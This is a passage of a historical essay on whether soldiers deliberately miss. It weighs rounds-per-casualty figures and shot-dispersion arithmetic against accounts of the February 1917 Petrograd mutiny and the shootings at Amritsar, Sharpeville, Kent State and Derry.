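Infantrymen with SLRs needed 187 shots per casualty on patrol and 517 against bunkers. Nothing suggests that they were less willing to kill when attacking bunkers, where the enemy had cover and had chosen the ground. In a patrol encounter, machine-gunners used about three times as many rounds as the men with SLRs. If rounds per casualty measured reluctance to kill, machine-gunners would be the most reluctant men in the section, but Marshall thought machine-gun crews were the most reliable firers.

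The machine-gunners were mostly providing suppressive fire, which means shooting to stop the enemy from moving or shooting back. A soldier who does this well may hit nobody. Even the riflemen seldom saw a target. Nearly 80 percent of engagements took place within 30 metres, but visibility in the jungle was often only three to five metres. Soldiers shot at voices, muzzle flashes and moving leaves. One battalion's rule of thumb for night ambushes was to fire 200 rounds from each machine gun and four magazines from every other weapon, whether or not anyone had identified a target.

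Targets that do appear are often gone in seconds. Isegoria's *Only bullets that hit count* (2019) quotes the small-arms analyst Emeric Daniau on American tests in which the spread of shots grew from about 3 mils to more than 7 as soldiers got less time to see the target. (A mil is 1/6,400 of a full circle.) In combat, a soldier must also show himself for about as long as he takes to aim, so he has good reason to hurry.

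Soldiers also misjudge distance. *Weapons of the Second Iowa?* (2011) quotes an 1806 British guide for light infantry officers that described a practice target with three horizontal bars. Soldiers were to aim at the lowest bar at 100 to 200 yards and higher at longer distances. A soldier who overestimated the distance would therefore shoot over the enemy while following his training. Black-powder smoke made distances harder to judge after the first volley.

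Finally, some of the rounds in these totals were never fired. If a clerk subtracts the ammunition a unit returns from the ammunition it received, every round that a soldier dropped, abandoned or gave away counts as fired.

Very different armies can also fire a similar number of rounds per casualty. In one battle of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, according to Civil War News' *Were Civil War Soldiers Good Marksmen*, the Germans fired 80,000 rounds and caused about 400 French casualties. That is about 200 rounds per casualty, close to the 187 for Australians using SLRs on patrol a century later. Weapons, ranges and training had all changed, so the match is probably a coincidence.

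### How wider spread imitates deliberate missing

Suppose a soldier shoots from 100 metres away at a square target 0.5 metres wide, roughly the size of the head and shoulders of a man lying down. He aims at the centre, and his shots scatter around it in a bell curve, with the same spread vertically and horizontally. One mil at 100 metres is about 9.8 centimetres, so if his dispersion is 10 mils, the standard deviation σ of his shots is 0.98 metres.

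The chance that a shot lands within 0.25 metres of the centre in one direction is

2Φ(0.25/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.98 this comes to 0.20. A hit has to be close enough in both height and width, so the chance of a hit is 0.20 × 0.20, or about 4 percent.

If the dispersion is 20 mils, σ is 1.96 metres, the chance in each direction falls to 0.10, and the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. The shots spread over four times the area, so a quarter as many hit the target.

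Now let 100 soldiers fire one round each.

- If all of them try to hit and their dispersion is 10 mils, they can expect 4 hits.
- If 75 of them deliberately fire into the sky and the other 25 shoot as before, they can expect 1 hit.
- If all of them try to hit but their dispersion is 20 mils, they can also expect 1 hit.

A count of rounds and casualties alone cannot show how many men missed on purpose, because the number of hits depends on both the share of men who tried to hit and the spread of their shots. The expected number of casualties is the same whether three-quarters of the men missed on purpose or everyone tried but their shots spread twice as widely.

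Both dispersions are realistic. A 1971 Rand Corporation model assumed 8 mils for a rifleman shooting from a foxhole and 20 mils for a man shooting from the hip. British troops on patrol in Malaya had wider dispersions than either, at 25 to 34 mils with rifles and carbines at 70 metres. Salt derived these figures by calculating the dispersion that would produce the hit rate in each source, given the range and target size. He often had to assume the target size.

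Salt found only 19 usable sources, with 83 data points: 35 from range trials, 22 from combat, 13 from analysts' models, 8 from police shootings and 5 from qualification scores. He says the data are too sparse for statistically rigorous conclusions. His figure for the spread of shots from the Australian SLR is 118 to 129 mils, or about seven degrees, at an average range of 23 metres. With a spread that wide, the data could not show whether a soldier had deliberately raised his muzzle by three degrees. The Australians were aiming better than the figure implies, because Salt's method treats every shot as aimed at a visible man. He points out that a soldier who is unsure of the enemy's position by three metres would produce almost the same curve.

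### Shooting where mercy is not the cause

Hit rates can be low even in exercises, where soldiers have no reason to spare the targets. *Rate of Fire Against Men* (Formica and Myers, 2025) describes a US Army exercise in which small teams of infantrymen attacked a bunker guarded by five man-shaped targets. The organisers stapled a paper plate over the centre of each target to mark the vital organs, then compared the holes in the plates with the rounds each team had used. The plates were hit by 13.3 percent of rounds by day and 5.5 percent at night. Daytime rates for individual teams ranged from under 2 percent to 41 percent.

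These figures count only vital hits, so a bullet through the target's shoulder was a miss, and the share of rounds that hit the targets anywhere was presumably higher. The teams also carried a light machine gun, which is meant to fire many rounds. Formica and Myers warn that the results apply to one unit at one time. Still, about seven rounds in eight missed the vital zone even though no one was shooting back and the targets were not people. Teams that fired more rounds tended to hit with a smaller share of them, and those that fired more than 300 rarely put over 15 percent on the plates.

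The exercise explains only part of the gap. One casualty per 187 shots is a hit rate of about 0.5 percent, some 25 times lower than the daytime score. The jungle and the enemy's fire have to account for the rest.

Police records show that people shoot badly even at very short range. Estimates worked back from the dispersions in Salt suggest that New York officers hit with about 38 percent of their shots at one metre, 17 percent at 4.5 metres and 9 percent at 10.5 metres. Up to 77 percent of the incidents happened in poor light, and a 1981 report found no sign in 70 percent of cases that the officer had used his sights. Some of these officers may have been reluctant to kill, but a patrolman usually decides for himself whether to shoot, so he has little reason to miss on purpose when he could hold his fire.

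Salt found that within about 100 metres, dispersion grew as targets got closer, and he tentatively blamed hasty shooting under stress. Haste may also have affected men in British range trials of an anti-tank weapon during the Second World War. They hit less often when the tank was driving towards them, and put this down to a "sense of hurry".

The strongest support for Grossman comes from David Rowland, an analyst at the British Defence Operational Analysis Establishment. He compared more than 100 small battles, from the Boer War to the Second World War, with field trials in which soldiers shot at each other with harmless laser equipment. Defenders' rifle fire almost always stopped an attack in the trials, but attacks often succeeded in real battles. Dupuy (1990), in *Military History and Validation of Combat Models*, reports that soldiers' performance was 7 to 10 times lower in battle, and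 thought this proved Marshall essentially correct. One-seventh is about 14 percent, close to Marshall's figure of 15 percent.

The match means little, because raising the dispersion from 10 to about 26 mils in the calculation above also cuts the hits to a seventh, even with every man trying to hit. A battle adds both the danger of dying and the act of killing to what soldiers face in a laser trial, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of fear from that of reluctance to kill. Dupuy himself called fear the most important thing missing from peacetime exercises.

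Grossman and Dupuy also describe Rowland's conclusion differently. Grossman writes that the researchers named "unwillingness to take part" as the main factor. Dupuy, in a passage in the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare*, writes that Rowland "does not attempt to say why this is so". They may have read different versions of the work. But even Grossman's wording would include a soldier who keeps his head down out of terror, not to avoid killing.

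### What would show intent

Evidence of where individual soldiers aimed would be more useful than any total of rounds fired. It could come from a witness close enough to see the angle of one man's rifle, or from bullet marks on a wall behind the target. Raising the muzzle by three degrees puts a shot about five metres too high at 100 metres. With a dispersion of 10 mils, or about one metre at that range, shots aimed at people would cluster around chest height, and deliberately high shots would form a second cluster well above it. If everyone were just shooting badly, the marks would form a single wide cluster, and many bullets would strike the ground in front of the target.

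Researchers could also compare how often the same soldiers hit different targets. If a company hit armed opponents with 4 percent of its shots and unarmed people with 1 percent, at the same range, in the same light and under no more danger, poor marksmanship would not be a good explanation for the difference. Battlefield records almost never allow this comparison, because range, cover and enemy fire all change together.

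A consistent upward bias would also count as evidence of deliberate missing, once investigators had ruled out the weapon and the training as causes. In the forum thread *Aim Low*, the owner of a replica Enfield finds that its shots land about 12 inches high on the range, and recoil can lift the later rounds of an automatic burst. Hall and Ross list several complaints about Australian marksmanship, including that soldiers aimed off target on purpose because exercises with blank ammunition had encouraged the habit. Those soldiers would have missed deliberately, in a sense, without wanting to spare anyone. A three-degree tilt produces a miss of five metres, far more than 12 inches, so a large bias would be hard to blame on the sights, though it could still be warning fire.

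## Petrograd in February 1917: troops firing over the crowd

On 26 February 1917 the chief of the secret police in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, reported that troops had fired over the heads of demonstrators and that the demonstrators had laughed. The troops had also fired into them, and police had picked up about 40 bodies from a single square. A company that had fired on that square mutinied the next morning. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined the revolt, and within a week Tsar Nicholas II had abdicated. The sequence makes it tempting to treat shots into the air as the first step of a mutiny. (Dates here follow the old Russian calendar, 13 days behind the Western one.)

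### Cossacks who obeyed to the letter

The strikes began on 23 February, International Women's Day, when women in several textile factories walked out during a bread shortage. Trotsky's *The History of the Russian Revolution* gives a figure of about 90,000 strikers for that day and cites a government figure of 240,000 for the 25th. Trotsky was in New York at the time, so his street scenes come from other people's memoirs. He also tells them as a partisan, since he later became a leader of the Bolsheviks, who took power that October.

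General Sergei Khabalov, who commanded the Petrograd military district, had prepared a plan for such unrest. Police would act first, then Cossack cavalry with whips, and infantry with rifles only if both failed. During the first three days nobody had yet given a general order to shoot, so most soldiers who did not shoot were doing what their commanders wanted rather than holding fire.

The Cossacks had orders to break up the crowds but did noticeably less. Vasily Kayurov, a Bolshevik worker, recalled that 2,500 people from the Erikson works met a Cossack detachment in a narrow part of Sampsonievsky Prospect. The officers charged through the crowd. Their men followed in a long file through the gap, touching nobody, and one of them winked. After this had happened three or four times, the officers lined the Cossacks up across the street as a barrier. The Cossacks sat still while the workers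 ducked under the horses. An officer would have had trouble charging any of them with an offence, since they had all stayed where they were posted.

Khodnev, a loyal officer, remembered similar behaviour. He ordered a Cossack platoon to block a crowd heading for the Nikolaevsky bridge. Its commander took his time leading the men out of the yard, had them mount while Khodnev urged him on, and then let the crowd walk past. If Khodnev described this fairly, the commander was slow-walking the order. Khodnev wrote after his side had lost, and he had good reason to blame the Cossacks, but police officers made the same complaint at the time. One reported on the 25th that a newly arrived Cossack platoon had taken no steps to restore order, and another that some troops were encouraging the crowd to push harder.

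On the 25th, some of the cavalry did fire on demonstrators on Nevsky Prospect, the main avenue. According to Trotsky, Khabalov reported three dead and ten wounded. Another count is nine dead and nine wounded.

The leniency may have made the next day more dangerous, because people who believe that soldiers will not shoot have little reason to run when soldiers raise their rifles. Shurkanov, a police informer among the Bolsheviks, reported that two days of walking the streets unhindered had convinced people that the troops were on their side. Trotsky suspected Shurkanov of exaggerating because he wanted the authorities to use firearms, but thought the report was right on the whole.

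### Warning shots, or soldiers' own choice

On the evening of the 25th the tsar telegraphed from army headquarters, ordering Khabalov to end the disorders the next day. Khabalov gathered his district commanders about an hour later. After the revolution, he told a commission of inquiry that he had instructed them to disperse small, peaceful crowds with cavalry, but to open fire, after three warning signals, if a crowd was aggressive and carried flags.

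The 26th was a Sunday, and the city centre was quiet until the workers arrived, many of them across the frozen Neva. Globachev (1917), in *Report of the Chief of the Petrograd Okhranka, Major-General Globachev*, listed the shootings for the Ministry of Internal Affairs the same day. (The Okhranka was the secret police.)

| Place | What the troops fired | What Globachev reported |
|---|---|---|
| City Duma, 3.30 p.m. | Three blank rounds | The crowd dispersed |
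| Ligovskaya Street | Live rounds | Some injured |
| Znamenskaya Square | Live rounds | About 40 dead and about as many injured |
| Nevsky and Vladimirsky | Live rounds, at about 1,000 people | No casualty figure |
| Nevsky and Sadovaya | Live rounds, at about 5,000 people | No dead or injured found |
| Suvorovsky and 1st Rozhdestvenskaya, 5 p.m. | Live rounds | Ten dead, several injured |

Globachev describes the high firing further down. In the English translation, the troops fired over the crowds' heads "as a warning", and people laughed and stayed until live rounds hit them. But the Russian text describes this firing only as "preliminary" and directed upwards. Trotsky quotes what is plainly the same passage, and his version also calls the shots into the air "preliminary". Globachev therefore recorded that the high shots came first, but not who decided on them.

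Commanders must have arranged some of the harmless fire. Soldiers can fire blanks only if somebody has issued them, so the blanks used at the City Duma look like a deliberate attempt to scare people off. An entire volley that goes high also suggests an order to fire warning shots, since soldiers can obey an order more easily than they can coordinate disobedience without speaking.

As Khabalov described his instructions, troops were to warn the crowd with signals, normally bugle calls, and then open fire. The instructions did not include shots into the air. An officer who ordered a high volley was therefore adding a step, and a soldier who fired high after the third signal without such an order was missing deliberately.

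Ordered warning shots and deliberate missing could easily have happened at the same corner. An officer might order a first volley over the crowd, and some soldiers, finding that nobody objected to high shots, might keep aiming high after the order changed. Or the men might fire high on their own initiative, and an officer who preferred not to report disobedience might call it a warning. Globachev had a similar reason to prefer the word "preliminary". Troops firing high against orders would have meant a crisis for the ministry, whereas troops who warned first and killed only when the crowd defied them had behaved correctly. Trotsky doubted that the crowds had pelted the troops with stones and ice, a detail that also helped the troops' case, but he accepted the shots into the air and the laughter.

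Of the shootings on the list, the one at the corner of Nevsky and Sadovaya most likely involved deliberate missing. Soldiers fired live rounds at 5,000 people from street distance and should have hit somebody, yet the police found no casualties. Globachev presumed that the crowd had carried them away, and he may have been right, because demonstrators did remove their wounded at other places that day. But the police would also have found no casualties if the soldiers had all fired high.

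### The Volynsky company on Znamenskaya Square

The troops at Znamenskaya Square included the training company of the Volynsky Guards Regiment's reserve battalion. Training companies prepared future sergeants and corporals, and Khabalov relied on them because they were his best-disciplined men. One of this company's sergeants was Timofei Kirpichnikov, a wounded veteran of the Austrian front whom the men liked despite his sternness.

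According to the account in which the company's men aimed high, the crowd surrounded their patrols and talked to them, and the soldiers did little to move anyone. Their commander, Captain Lashkevich, arrested a corporal named Ilyin for inactivity and sent out stronger patrols, which did no better. A bugler then sounded the signal, but the people in the square stayed because they did not believe the soldiers would shoot. When the volleys came, some men fired into the air, and furious officers tore the rifles out of their hands and shot at the crowd themselves.

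The number of casualties makes it much easier to believe that a good many ordinary soldiers shot at people than that only officers did. Police collected about 80 dead and injured people, and the true number hit was probably higher, since friends helped some of the wounded away. Even if officers never missed and every bullet went through two people, they would have needed 40 shots to hit 80. A soldier's account of the next morning names three officers at the barracks. If those three did all the shooting, each fired 13 or 14 times with a rifle that held five rounds, while the crowd ran.

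The claim that others aimed high could still be true. If 100 men fired two volleys and half of them sent every round over the rooftops, the other half would still have fired 100 bullets at the crowd. The deaths show that some men shot to hit, but the number who did not could be anywhere from a handful to a majority.

It is also uncertain who fired. The Volynsky company was probably not the only unit that shot into the square, and many people believed that police were firing machine guns from rooftops and attics. Trotsky notes that a commission appointed after the revolution found no machine-gun nests, though he thought this did not settle the matter. In *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R*, an official Soviet history, a worker serving in the army tells of gendarmes disguised as soldiers of the Semyonovsky Regiment. These stories about police shifted blame for the shooting away from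 the soldiers. Two of the dead on the square wore army uniform, but Globachev thought they were probably demonstrators in borrowed clothes, an explanation that spared the ministry the news that soldiers had joined the crowd.

Kirpichnikov and his comrades gave their accounts only after the revolution had won, when few people had a stronger motive to say they had aimed high. Their company had fired on Znamenskaya Square on Sunday, but it became famous for starting the soldiers' revolt on Monday. The Provisional Government, which replaced the tsar, promoted Kirpichnikov and awarded him the St George Cross. It would have been very awkward for him to be known mainly as a sergeant in the company that shot the workers. His admirers also had a motive to exaggerate his role, and Soviet writers had a motive to play it down because he supported the Provisional Government against the Bolsheviks in April.

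The account of officers grabbing rifles is more credible than the rest of the story. A soldier who wanted only to clear himself could have just said that he fired high, without adding that officers noticed whose shots were missing and that people died anyway. Ilyin's arrest is also evidence of deliberate missing, because it concerns a named man who did too little before the shooting started. It is more likely than not that some of these men missed on purpose, though I would not put a number on it.

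### From firing high to mutiny

Another regiment, the Pavlovsky Guards, rebelled first. At about two in the afternoon on the 26th, workers ran to its barracks and told the men that soldiers in their own regiment's uniform were shooting people on the Nevsky. Towards evening the fourth company marched out to bring back the regiment's training company. It had about 30 rifles for many hundreds of men. It exchanged fire with mounted police, found no support and returned to barracks, where the authorities arrested 19 men and sent them to the Peter and Paul Fortress. In a report that Trotsky quotes, a police inspector attributed the rebellion to indignation at the training company for firing on the crowd.

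*The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R* reprints the reminiscences of Pazhetnykh, a soldier in the Volynsky regiment. He recalled that 18 of the men met in a dark corner of the barracks that night, after Kirpichnikov had read out the order to form up again at seven. They decided to assemble the company at six instead, before the officers came. Kirpichnikov explained the plan to about 350 men, who needed little persuading and said they would not fire on their own people even if they had to die for it.

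The soldiers' position had changed since the previous afternoon. By the usual account, the officers on the square had noticed who was firing high, and Lashkevich had already arrested one man for doing too little. If the company went out again, a reluctant soldier could expect an officer to watch him closely, and the men beside him would kill people whatever he did with his own rifle. Feaver's reasoning about detection and punishment suggests that secretly disobeying had become riskier, while open refusal had become safer because the whole company would refuse together in a city already in revolt. Nobody in the barracks left a record of thinking in these terms, but the explanation fits what they did.

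When Lashkevich greeted the company in the morning, the men shouted "Hurrah!" instead of the regulation reply. He asked what it meant, and a sergeant named Markov said it was a signal to disobey him. He tried to read out a telegram from the tsar, but the men banged their rifle butts on the floor and told the officers to leave. Markov and another man then fired from a window as the officers ran across the yard, and Lashkevich fell dead at the gate.

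The accounts disagree on the details. Khabalov first heard that the commander had either been killed by his men or shot himself. In the narrative of *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R.*, a junior officer dies with Lashkevich, but in the recollection printed a few lines later, the other officers escape. Some of the soldiers also said they had agreed overnight to harm nobody.

Whether or not anyone had planned it, the killing removed the option of going back. As Trotsky points out, the mutineers' only hope now lay in bringing in other units. The Preobrazhensky and Litovsky barracks stood next door, and the Volynsky men went straight there, shouting and firing into the air. (These shots were an alarm signal and spared nobody.) The military commission of the Duma, the Russian parliament, estimated the number of soldiers in revolt:

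- 600 on the afternoon of the 26th
- 10,200 on the morning of the 27th
- 25,700 at midday
- 66,700 that evening
- 127,000 on the evening of the 28th

The revolt grew so fast partly because each regiment that joined made it safer for the next. Nineteen arrests among 600 mutineers is a risk of about 3 percent per man, but among 66,700 it is only 0.03 percent. The actual risk was less even, because the authorities picked out ringleaders.

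The figures overstate how many men chose to rebel. The commission probably added up whole units, including soldiers who were swept along or wandered off. The 600 were presumably the Pavlovsky men, who were back under guard by nightfall, so the figures do not track one growing group. Some units resisted. Officers with a machine gun drove workers away from the Moscow Regiment's barracks before the regiment joined the revolt, and a bicycle battalion fought until an armoured car shelled its huts.

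Khabalov sent about 1,000 men under Colonel Kutyepov against the mutineers. "The regiment starts, starts under a brave, a resolute officer", Khabalov later testified, "but ... there are no results." Cossack patrols reported that the detachment could not advance and that its soldiers were mixing with the rebels. The men had marched off as ordered, but most of them then seem to have disappeared into the crowd.

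Soviet histories credited the Bolsheviks with preparing all this. *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R.* describes them as active everywhere, including inside the barracks. Trotsky, himself a Bolshevik, found that the party's leaders lagged behind events. The first leaflet addressed to the army came from a small group allied with the party, and it reached the soldiers after they had changed sides. A night of talk among men who had just shot at a crowd, or watched others do it, explains the Volynsky mutiny better than any leaflet does.

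### Why the army held in 1905

On Bloody Sunday, 9 January 1905, the same army had fired on workers marching to the Winter Palace in Petrograd (then St Petersburg) with a petition, and killed more than a hundred. No general mutiny followed. The main wave of mutinies came only after 17 October, when the tsar issued a manifesto promising civil liberties and an elected parliament. The historian John Bushnell, in *Mutiny amid Repression* (1985), counted at least 211 mutinies between that date and the end of the year. The army still crushed the revolution, including an armed rising in Moscow in December, and the regime survived.

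Bushnell argues that soldiers' behaviour depended on whether they thought the old authority still held. Many thought the manifesto had suspended it, so they mutinied, often over food, pay and treatment. Once the government showed that it was still in charge, they obeyed orders again, and men who had mutinied shot civilians a few weeks later. If he is right, mutinies and shootings show what soldiers expect to happen to them and reveal little about how they feel towards the crowd.

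The 211 mutinies of 1905 averaged nearly three a day, but they were scattered across the Russian Empire. Rebelling garrisons in different towns could not see one another, and loyal troops could deal with them one at a time. In 1917 rebelling soldiers walked from one barracks to the next in the capital, and the revolt spread faster than Khabalov could find troops to send against it.

The soldiers had changed too. Trotsky describes a garrison of 150,000, mostly half-trained reservists who expected to leave their families for the trenches of a failing war. The government's plan relied on only about 10,000 of them. The Semyonovsky Regiment had put down the Moscow rising in 1905, and the Izmailovsky had arrested the members of the first Petersburg soviet, or workers' council. By 1917 different men filled their barracks, and both regiments joined the revolt on 27 February or that night.

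A soldier in January 1905 also had no reason to think that refusal could succeed. By the morning of 27 February 1917, a soldier in Petrograd had seen four days of strikes, Cossacks letting crowds through, and demonstrators who came back after every volley. Trotsky argued that troops change sides when they are convinced that the rebels mean to win and that victory will protect the soldiers who help them. Trotsky was a partisan of the revolution, but his argument agrees with Bushnell's.

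### What people wrote down at the time

Globachev's report and the police complaints about the Cossacks were made at the time, by officials who wanted the troops to obey. They establish that soldiers fired over crowds on the 26th and that some cavalry had done less than their orders required. The evidence that individual men aimed high against orders is much weaker. The accounts of rifles torn from soldiers' hands, Kayurov's wink and the talk in the dark corner are later recollections, mostly by people on the winning side.

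The Petrograd case gives little support to the idea that shots into the air predict a mutiny. Officers had probably ordered some of the high volleys on the 26th, so their commander could not have used the volleys to identify the units that would rebel. The Volynsky company would have looked like one of his most dependable units that evening, because it had stood on the square where the most people died.

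## Crowd shootings where the rounds were counted: Amritsar, Sharpeville, Kent State and Derry

Investigators tried to establish both the number of rounds fired and the number of casualties after the shootings at Amritsar in British India (1919), Sharpeville in South Africa (1960), Kent State University in Ohio (1970) and Derry, also called Londonderry, in Northern Ireland (1972). Hardly anyone in these crowds shot at the troops, and the targets were in plain view, so these cases lack many of the complications of battle. Historians cannot compare rounds with casualties in Petrograd because nobody counted the bullets that troops fired there.

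Amritsar had by far the highest casualty rate, at about 92 dead and wounded per 100 rounds, compared with about 20 at Kent State. The crowds and the places differed so much that they could explain the whole gap, so these rates don't show that the soldiers at Amritsar were willing to kill and that most of the Ohio guardsmen were not.

### Amritsar and the order to fire low

On 13 April 1919, three days after rioters murdered several Europeans in Amritsar, Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer marched 50 riflemen into the city's Jallianwala Bagh, a piece of waste ground almost enclosed by buildings. He had banned meetings that morning, and probably 10,000 to 20,000 people had gathered there. According to the Disorders Inquiry Committee (1920), appointed by the government of India, Dyer gave no warning and kept his men firing for about ten minutes while people tried to escape.

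The troops fired 1,650 rounds, or 33 per man. The committee put the dead at about 379 and assumed three times as many wounded, or about 1,140, so three-quarters of the usual casualty figure is an estimate. The number of dead is also disputed. Open's *Jallianwala Bagh* puts it at 500 to 600, based on volunteers' visits to homes, and Origins' *The Amritsar Massacre* gives early estimates from 291 to 1,000. If 500 to 600 people died and three were wounded for each death, there would have been 2,000 to 2,400 casualties, more than the number of rounds fired.

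Many accounts of Amritsar say that some soldiers first shot into the air and that Dyer shouted, "Fire low. What have you been brought here for?" Lawrence College's *General Dyer* repeats this story without naming a witness. Captain Briggs, an officer who stood beside Dyer, contradicted it. Parker-Galbreath's *25th County of London Cyclist Battalion* quotes a 1985 book in which Briggs is impressed that no man hesitated or fired high.

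The Tribune's *The Butcher of Amritsar*, an extract from Nigel Collett's biography of Dyer, includes two more accounts that support Briggs. Dyer's bodyguard, Sergeant Anderson, recalled that the troops obeyed their officer "implicitly" and did not fire wildly. Two Gurkhas on leave said with relish that they had fired every round they had. Briggs and Anderson may have wanted to defend the troops' discipline, and the Gurkhas may have been boasting to the British official who questioned them. Still, no named or identifiable witness supports the story of the shout, while all of these witnesses are named or identifiable.

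If Dyer did shout "Fire low", he may have been correcting bad shooting, since men in a hurry tend to shoot high, and Collett thinks many of the soldiers were severely frightened. Only the second half of the remark suggests that Dyer suspected them of sparing people. The correction would also have left little time for deliberate missing. If each of the 50 men had fired his first five rounds over the wall, those 250 rounds would have been 15 percent of the total. Afterwards Dyer personally directed the fire at the densest parts of the crowd.

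The same committee investigated riots in Ahmedabad that week, where police and troops fired 748 rounds over three days. It knew of 28 dead and 123 wounded, or 20 casualties per 100 rounds. But some of the shooting was very accurate. A lieutenant fired one warning shot, which had no effect, and then had four men fire a round each. Three people appeared to fall. Two other officers each ordered three men to fire, and they reported two people hit and three wounded. If those six men also fired once each, 8 of the 10 shots hit someone.

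The other 738 rounds caused about 143 known casualties, or 19 per 100. Some soldiers may have aimed high when no officer was picking out three or four men by name. However, the committee thought there were casualties it had not traced, and officers are likely to remember the volleys that worked.

Some of the restraint in Ahmedabad had official approval. The commander had proclaimed that troops would fire at any gathering of more than ten people. The committee found that the troops had not applied this order literally, and praised them for it.

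### Sharpeville's missing ammunition records

On 21 March 1960 police in Sharpeville fired on a crowd protesting against the pass laws, which forced black South Africans to carry identity documents. The official figures are 69 dead and 180 wounded. The historians Nancy Clark and William Worger later examined autopsy and hospital records that had been closed to researchers under apartheid. In The Conversation's *Sharpeville*, they report at least 91 dead and 281 injured, but Daily Maverick, a South African news site, cites the same research for at least 238 wounded.

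The number of rounds fired at Sharpeville is much less certain. Reeves (1974), who was bishop of Johannesburg at the time of the massacre, gives 705 in *Sharpeville*. Martin, in *Sharpeville*, follows the historian Philip Frankel in giving 4,000, and adds that the police "misplaced" their records of the ammunition they had issued and used. Clark and Worger's casualty figures give 53 casualties per 100 rounds if the police fired 705 rounds, and 9 if they fired 4,000.

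Clark and Worger found that at least 13 policemen had Sten submachine guns and fired into the crowd from three to five metres away. A Sten magazine holds about 30 rounds, so one magazine each would account for about 400 of the 705 rounds. The photographer Ian Berry, in an account published by Magnum Photos, said that his pictures showed police reloading, so 705 may be too low. But Davidson (1976), a newspaper reader summarising Reeves, wrote that the firing lasted 40 seconds. Martin says that about 200 of the police had firearms, so to reach 4,000 rounds each would have had to fire 20 in that time, which is a lot for anyone without an automatic weapon.

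Reeves counted 155 shots that entered the Sharpeville victims from the back and 30 from the front, and Clark and Worger also found that more than three-quarters of the victims had wounds in the back. Many police evidently kept shooting at people who were running away, but the wounds can't show whether other officers fired high.

It is also unclear whether the police at Sharpeville were ordered to fire. Clark and Worger conclude from police testimony that the officer in charge ordered them to shoot. In Frankel's reconstruction, a constable heard a word like "shot" and fired, which led the others to fire. The N.Z. Press Association reported in *Sharpeville Commission Gives No Findings* that the official commission gave no findings, so it did not settle the question. If Frankel is right, a policeman who held fire was not disobeying an order.

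### What the guardsmen at Kent State said

According to Kent State University, when the Ohio National Guard reached Kent on the night of 2 May 1970, a military training building on campus was burning and well over 1,000 demonstrators surrounded it. Two days later, guardsmen shot at students on the campus. A presidential commission found that they fired 61 shots in 13 seconds, hitting 13 students and killing four of them. Other counts go as high as 67. The Harvard Crimson's *Commission Asks Ban on Live Ammo* (1970) reported the commission's finding that there was no sniper and that the weight of evidence was against any order to fire. In 2010 two audio analysts thought they heard an order on a student's tape recording, but the Justice Department later found the tape inconclusive.

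Without an order to fire, a guardsman who shot into the air was doing more than his officers demanded, since the men who held their fire were obeying too. But guardsmen may have believed that there was an order. According to the Justice Department's summary of the FBI investigation, most of those who fired said they did so after hearing others fire, or because they assumed that someone had ordered shots into the air. On that account, their shots were a mistaken attempt at warning fire, so they were not trying to deceive anyone.

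Twenty-eight guardsmen admitted firing, and many said they had aimed into the air or at the ground, though the published summary does not support an exact count of those who fired high. Only five men in Troop G, the unit nearest the students' side of the hill, admitted shooting at the crowd or at a particular student, with eight shots between them. A Guard chaplain assigned to find out who had shot where asked one man whether he had fired up or down. "Right down the gulley", the man replied, and he seemed glad of it. Because it was damaging to him, his admission is more believable than a claim to have fired into the air.

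Thirteen students were hit, so even if each of the eight admitted shots hit a different student, other bullets must have hit five more, unless one bullet struck two people. The real number was probably higher, because all four of the dead were about 80 metres away or farther, and all eight shots were unlikely to hit at that range. Some of the men who said they had fired harmlessly had therefore probably fired at people, or had fired so carelessly that they hit people anyway. A bullet aimed at the ground can ricochet, and one that barely clears the nearest student can hit somebody behind.

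The statements about firing high could still be mostly true, since at least 48 of the 61 bullets hit nobody, which is more misses than those statements require. But National Geographic's *50 years ago, the Kent State shootings sparked student unrest across America* reports that the commission condemned "indiscriminate firing", which would also produce many misses without any wish to spare the students.

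### Derry, where soldiers claimed to have hit gunmen

On 30 January 1972, British paratroopers went into the Bogside, a nationalist district of Derry, after a banned civil rights march. They fired more than 100 rounds there within about ten minutes, according to *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* (Saville, Hoyt and Toohey, 2010). Two soldiers had already fired five rounds nearby. The gunfire killed 13 people and injured about 15 more, a few of them with fragments or flying debris. The first official inquiry, under Lord Widgery in 1972, put the total at 108 shots. Widgery thought the soldiers' accounts were generally truthful, according to CAIN, an online archive on the Northern Ireland conflict.

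The second inquiry concluded that many of the soldiers had lied. With one exception, every soldier it held responsible for a casualty said he had shot someone who had a gun or a bomb. The exception said he had fired at a man throwing down bottles of acid, and the inquiry accepted this. None of the people they hit was threatening to kill or seriously injure anyone, and many were running or crawling away. One lance corporal initially said nothing about killing a 17-year-old behind a barricade, then claimed he had shot a nail bomber. Another soldier falsely denied firing in a courtyard where one of his bullets had killed two people.

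These men did not use the obvious excuse that they had fired high, probably because their written instructions, known as the Yellow Card, permitted only aimed shots. A soldier who said he had fired over the crowd would have been admitting that he had broken the rules, so he needed to say he had aimed at someone armed. Whether soldiers claim to have missed deliberately depends partly on which account is safest under their rules, so the number of such claims in one army is a poor guide to the number in another.

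At Derry, the commander of Mortar Platoon, whom the inquiry called Lieutenant N, did fire over people's heads. Shortly after the vehicles arrived, he fired three rounds up an alleyway, which hit buildings and injured no one. Saville and colleagues concluded that he wanted to frighten people into moving and had no justification for firing. These were the first rifle shots after the soldiers had entered the Bogside. Some paratroopers who heard them concluded that they were under attack or that a comrade was responding to an attack, which made them readier to shoot. Shots that hit no one can therefore contribute to deaths when nearby soldiers do not know who is firing or why.

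### Why the casualty rates differ

The table gives the dead and wounded per 100 rounds. It includes Ahmedabad as a comparison from the same week and the same inquiry as Amritsar.

| Shooting | Rounds | Dead | Wounded | Casualties per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amritsar, official figures | 1,650 | 379 | about 1,140 (estimate) | 92 |
| Ahmedabad | 748 | 28 | 123 | 20 |
| Sharpeville, official casualties | 705 | 69 | 180 | 35 |
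| Sharpeville, revised casualties | 705 | 91 | 281 | 53 |
| Sharpeville, revised casualties and higher round count | 4,000 | 91 | 281 | 9 |
| Kent State | 61–67 | 4 | 9 | 19–21 |
| Derry | about 108 | 13 | about 15 | 26 |

A simple formula shows why these rates do not measure reluctance to kill. Let *f* be the share of rounds that soldiers fired at people, *p* the chance that such a round hit anybody, and *m* the average number of people hurt by a round that hit. Let *c* be the number of casualties per 100 rounds from other causes, such as crushing. Then

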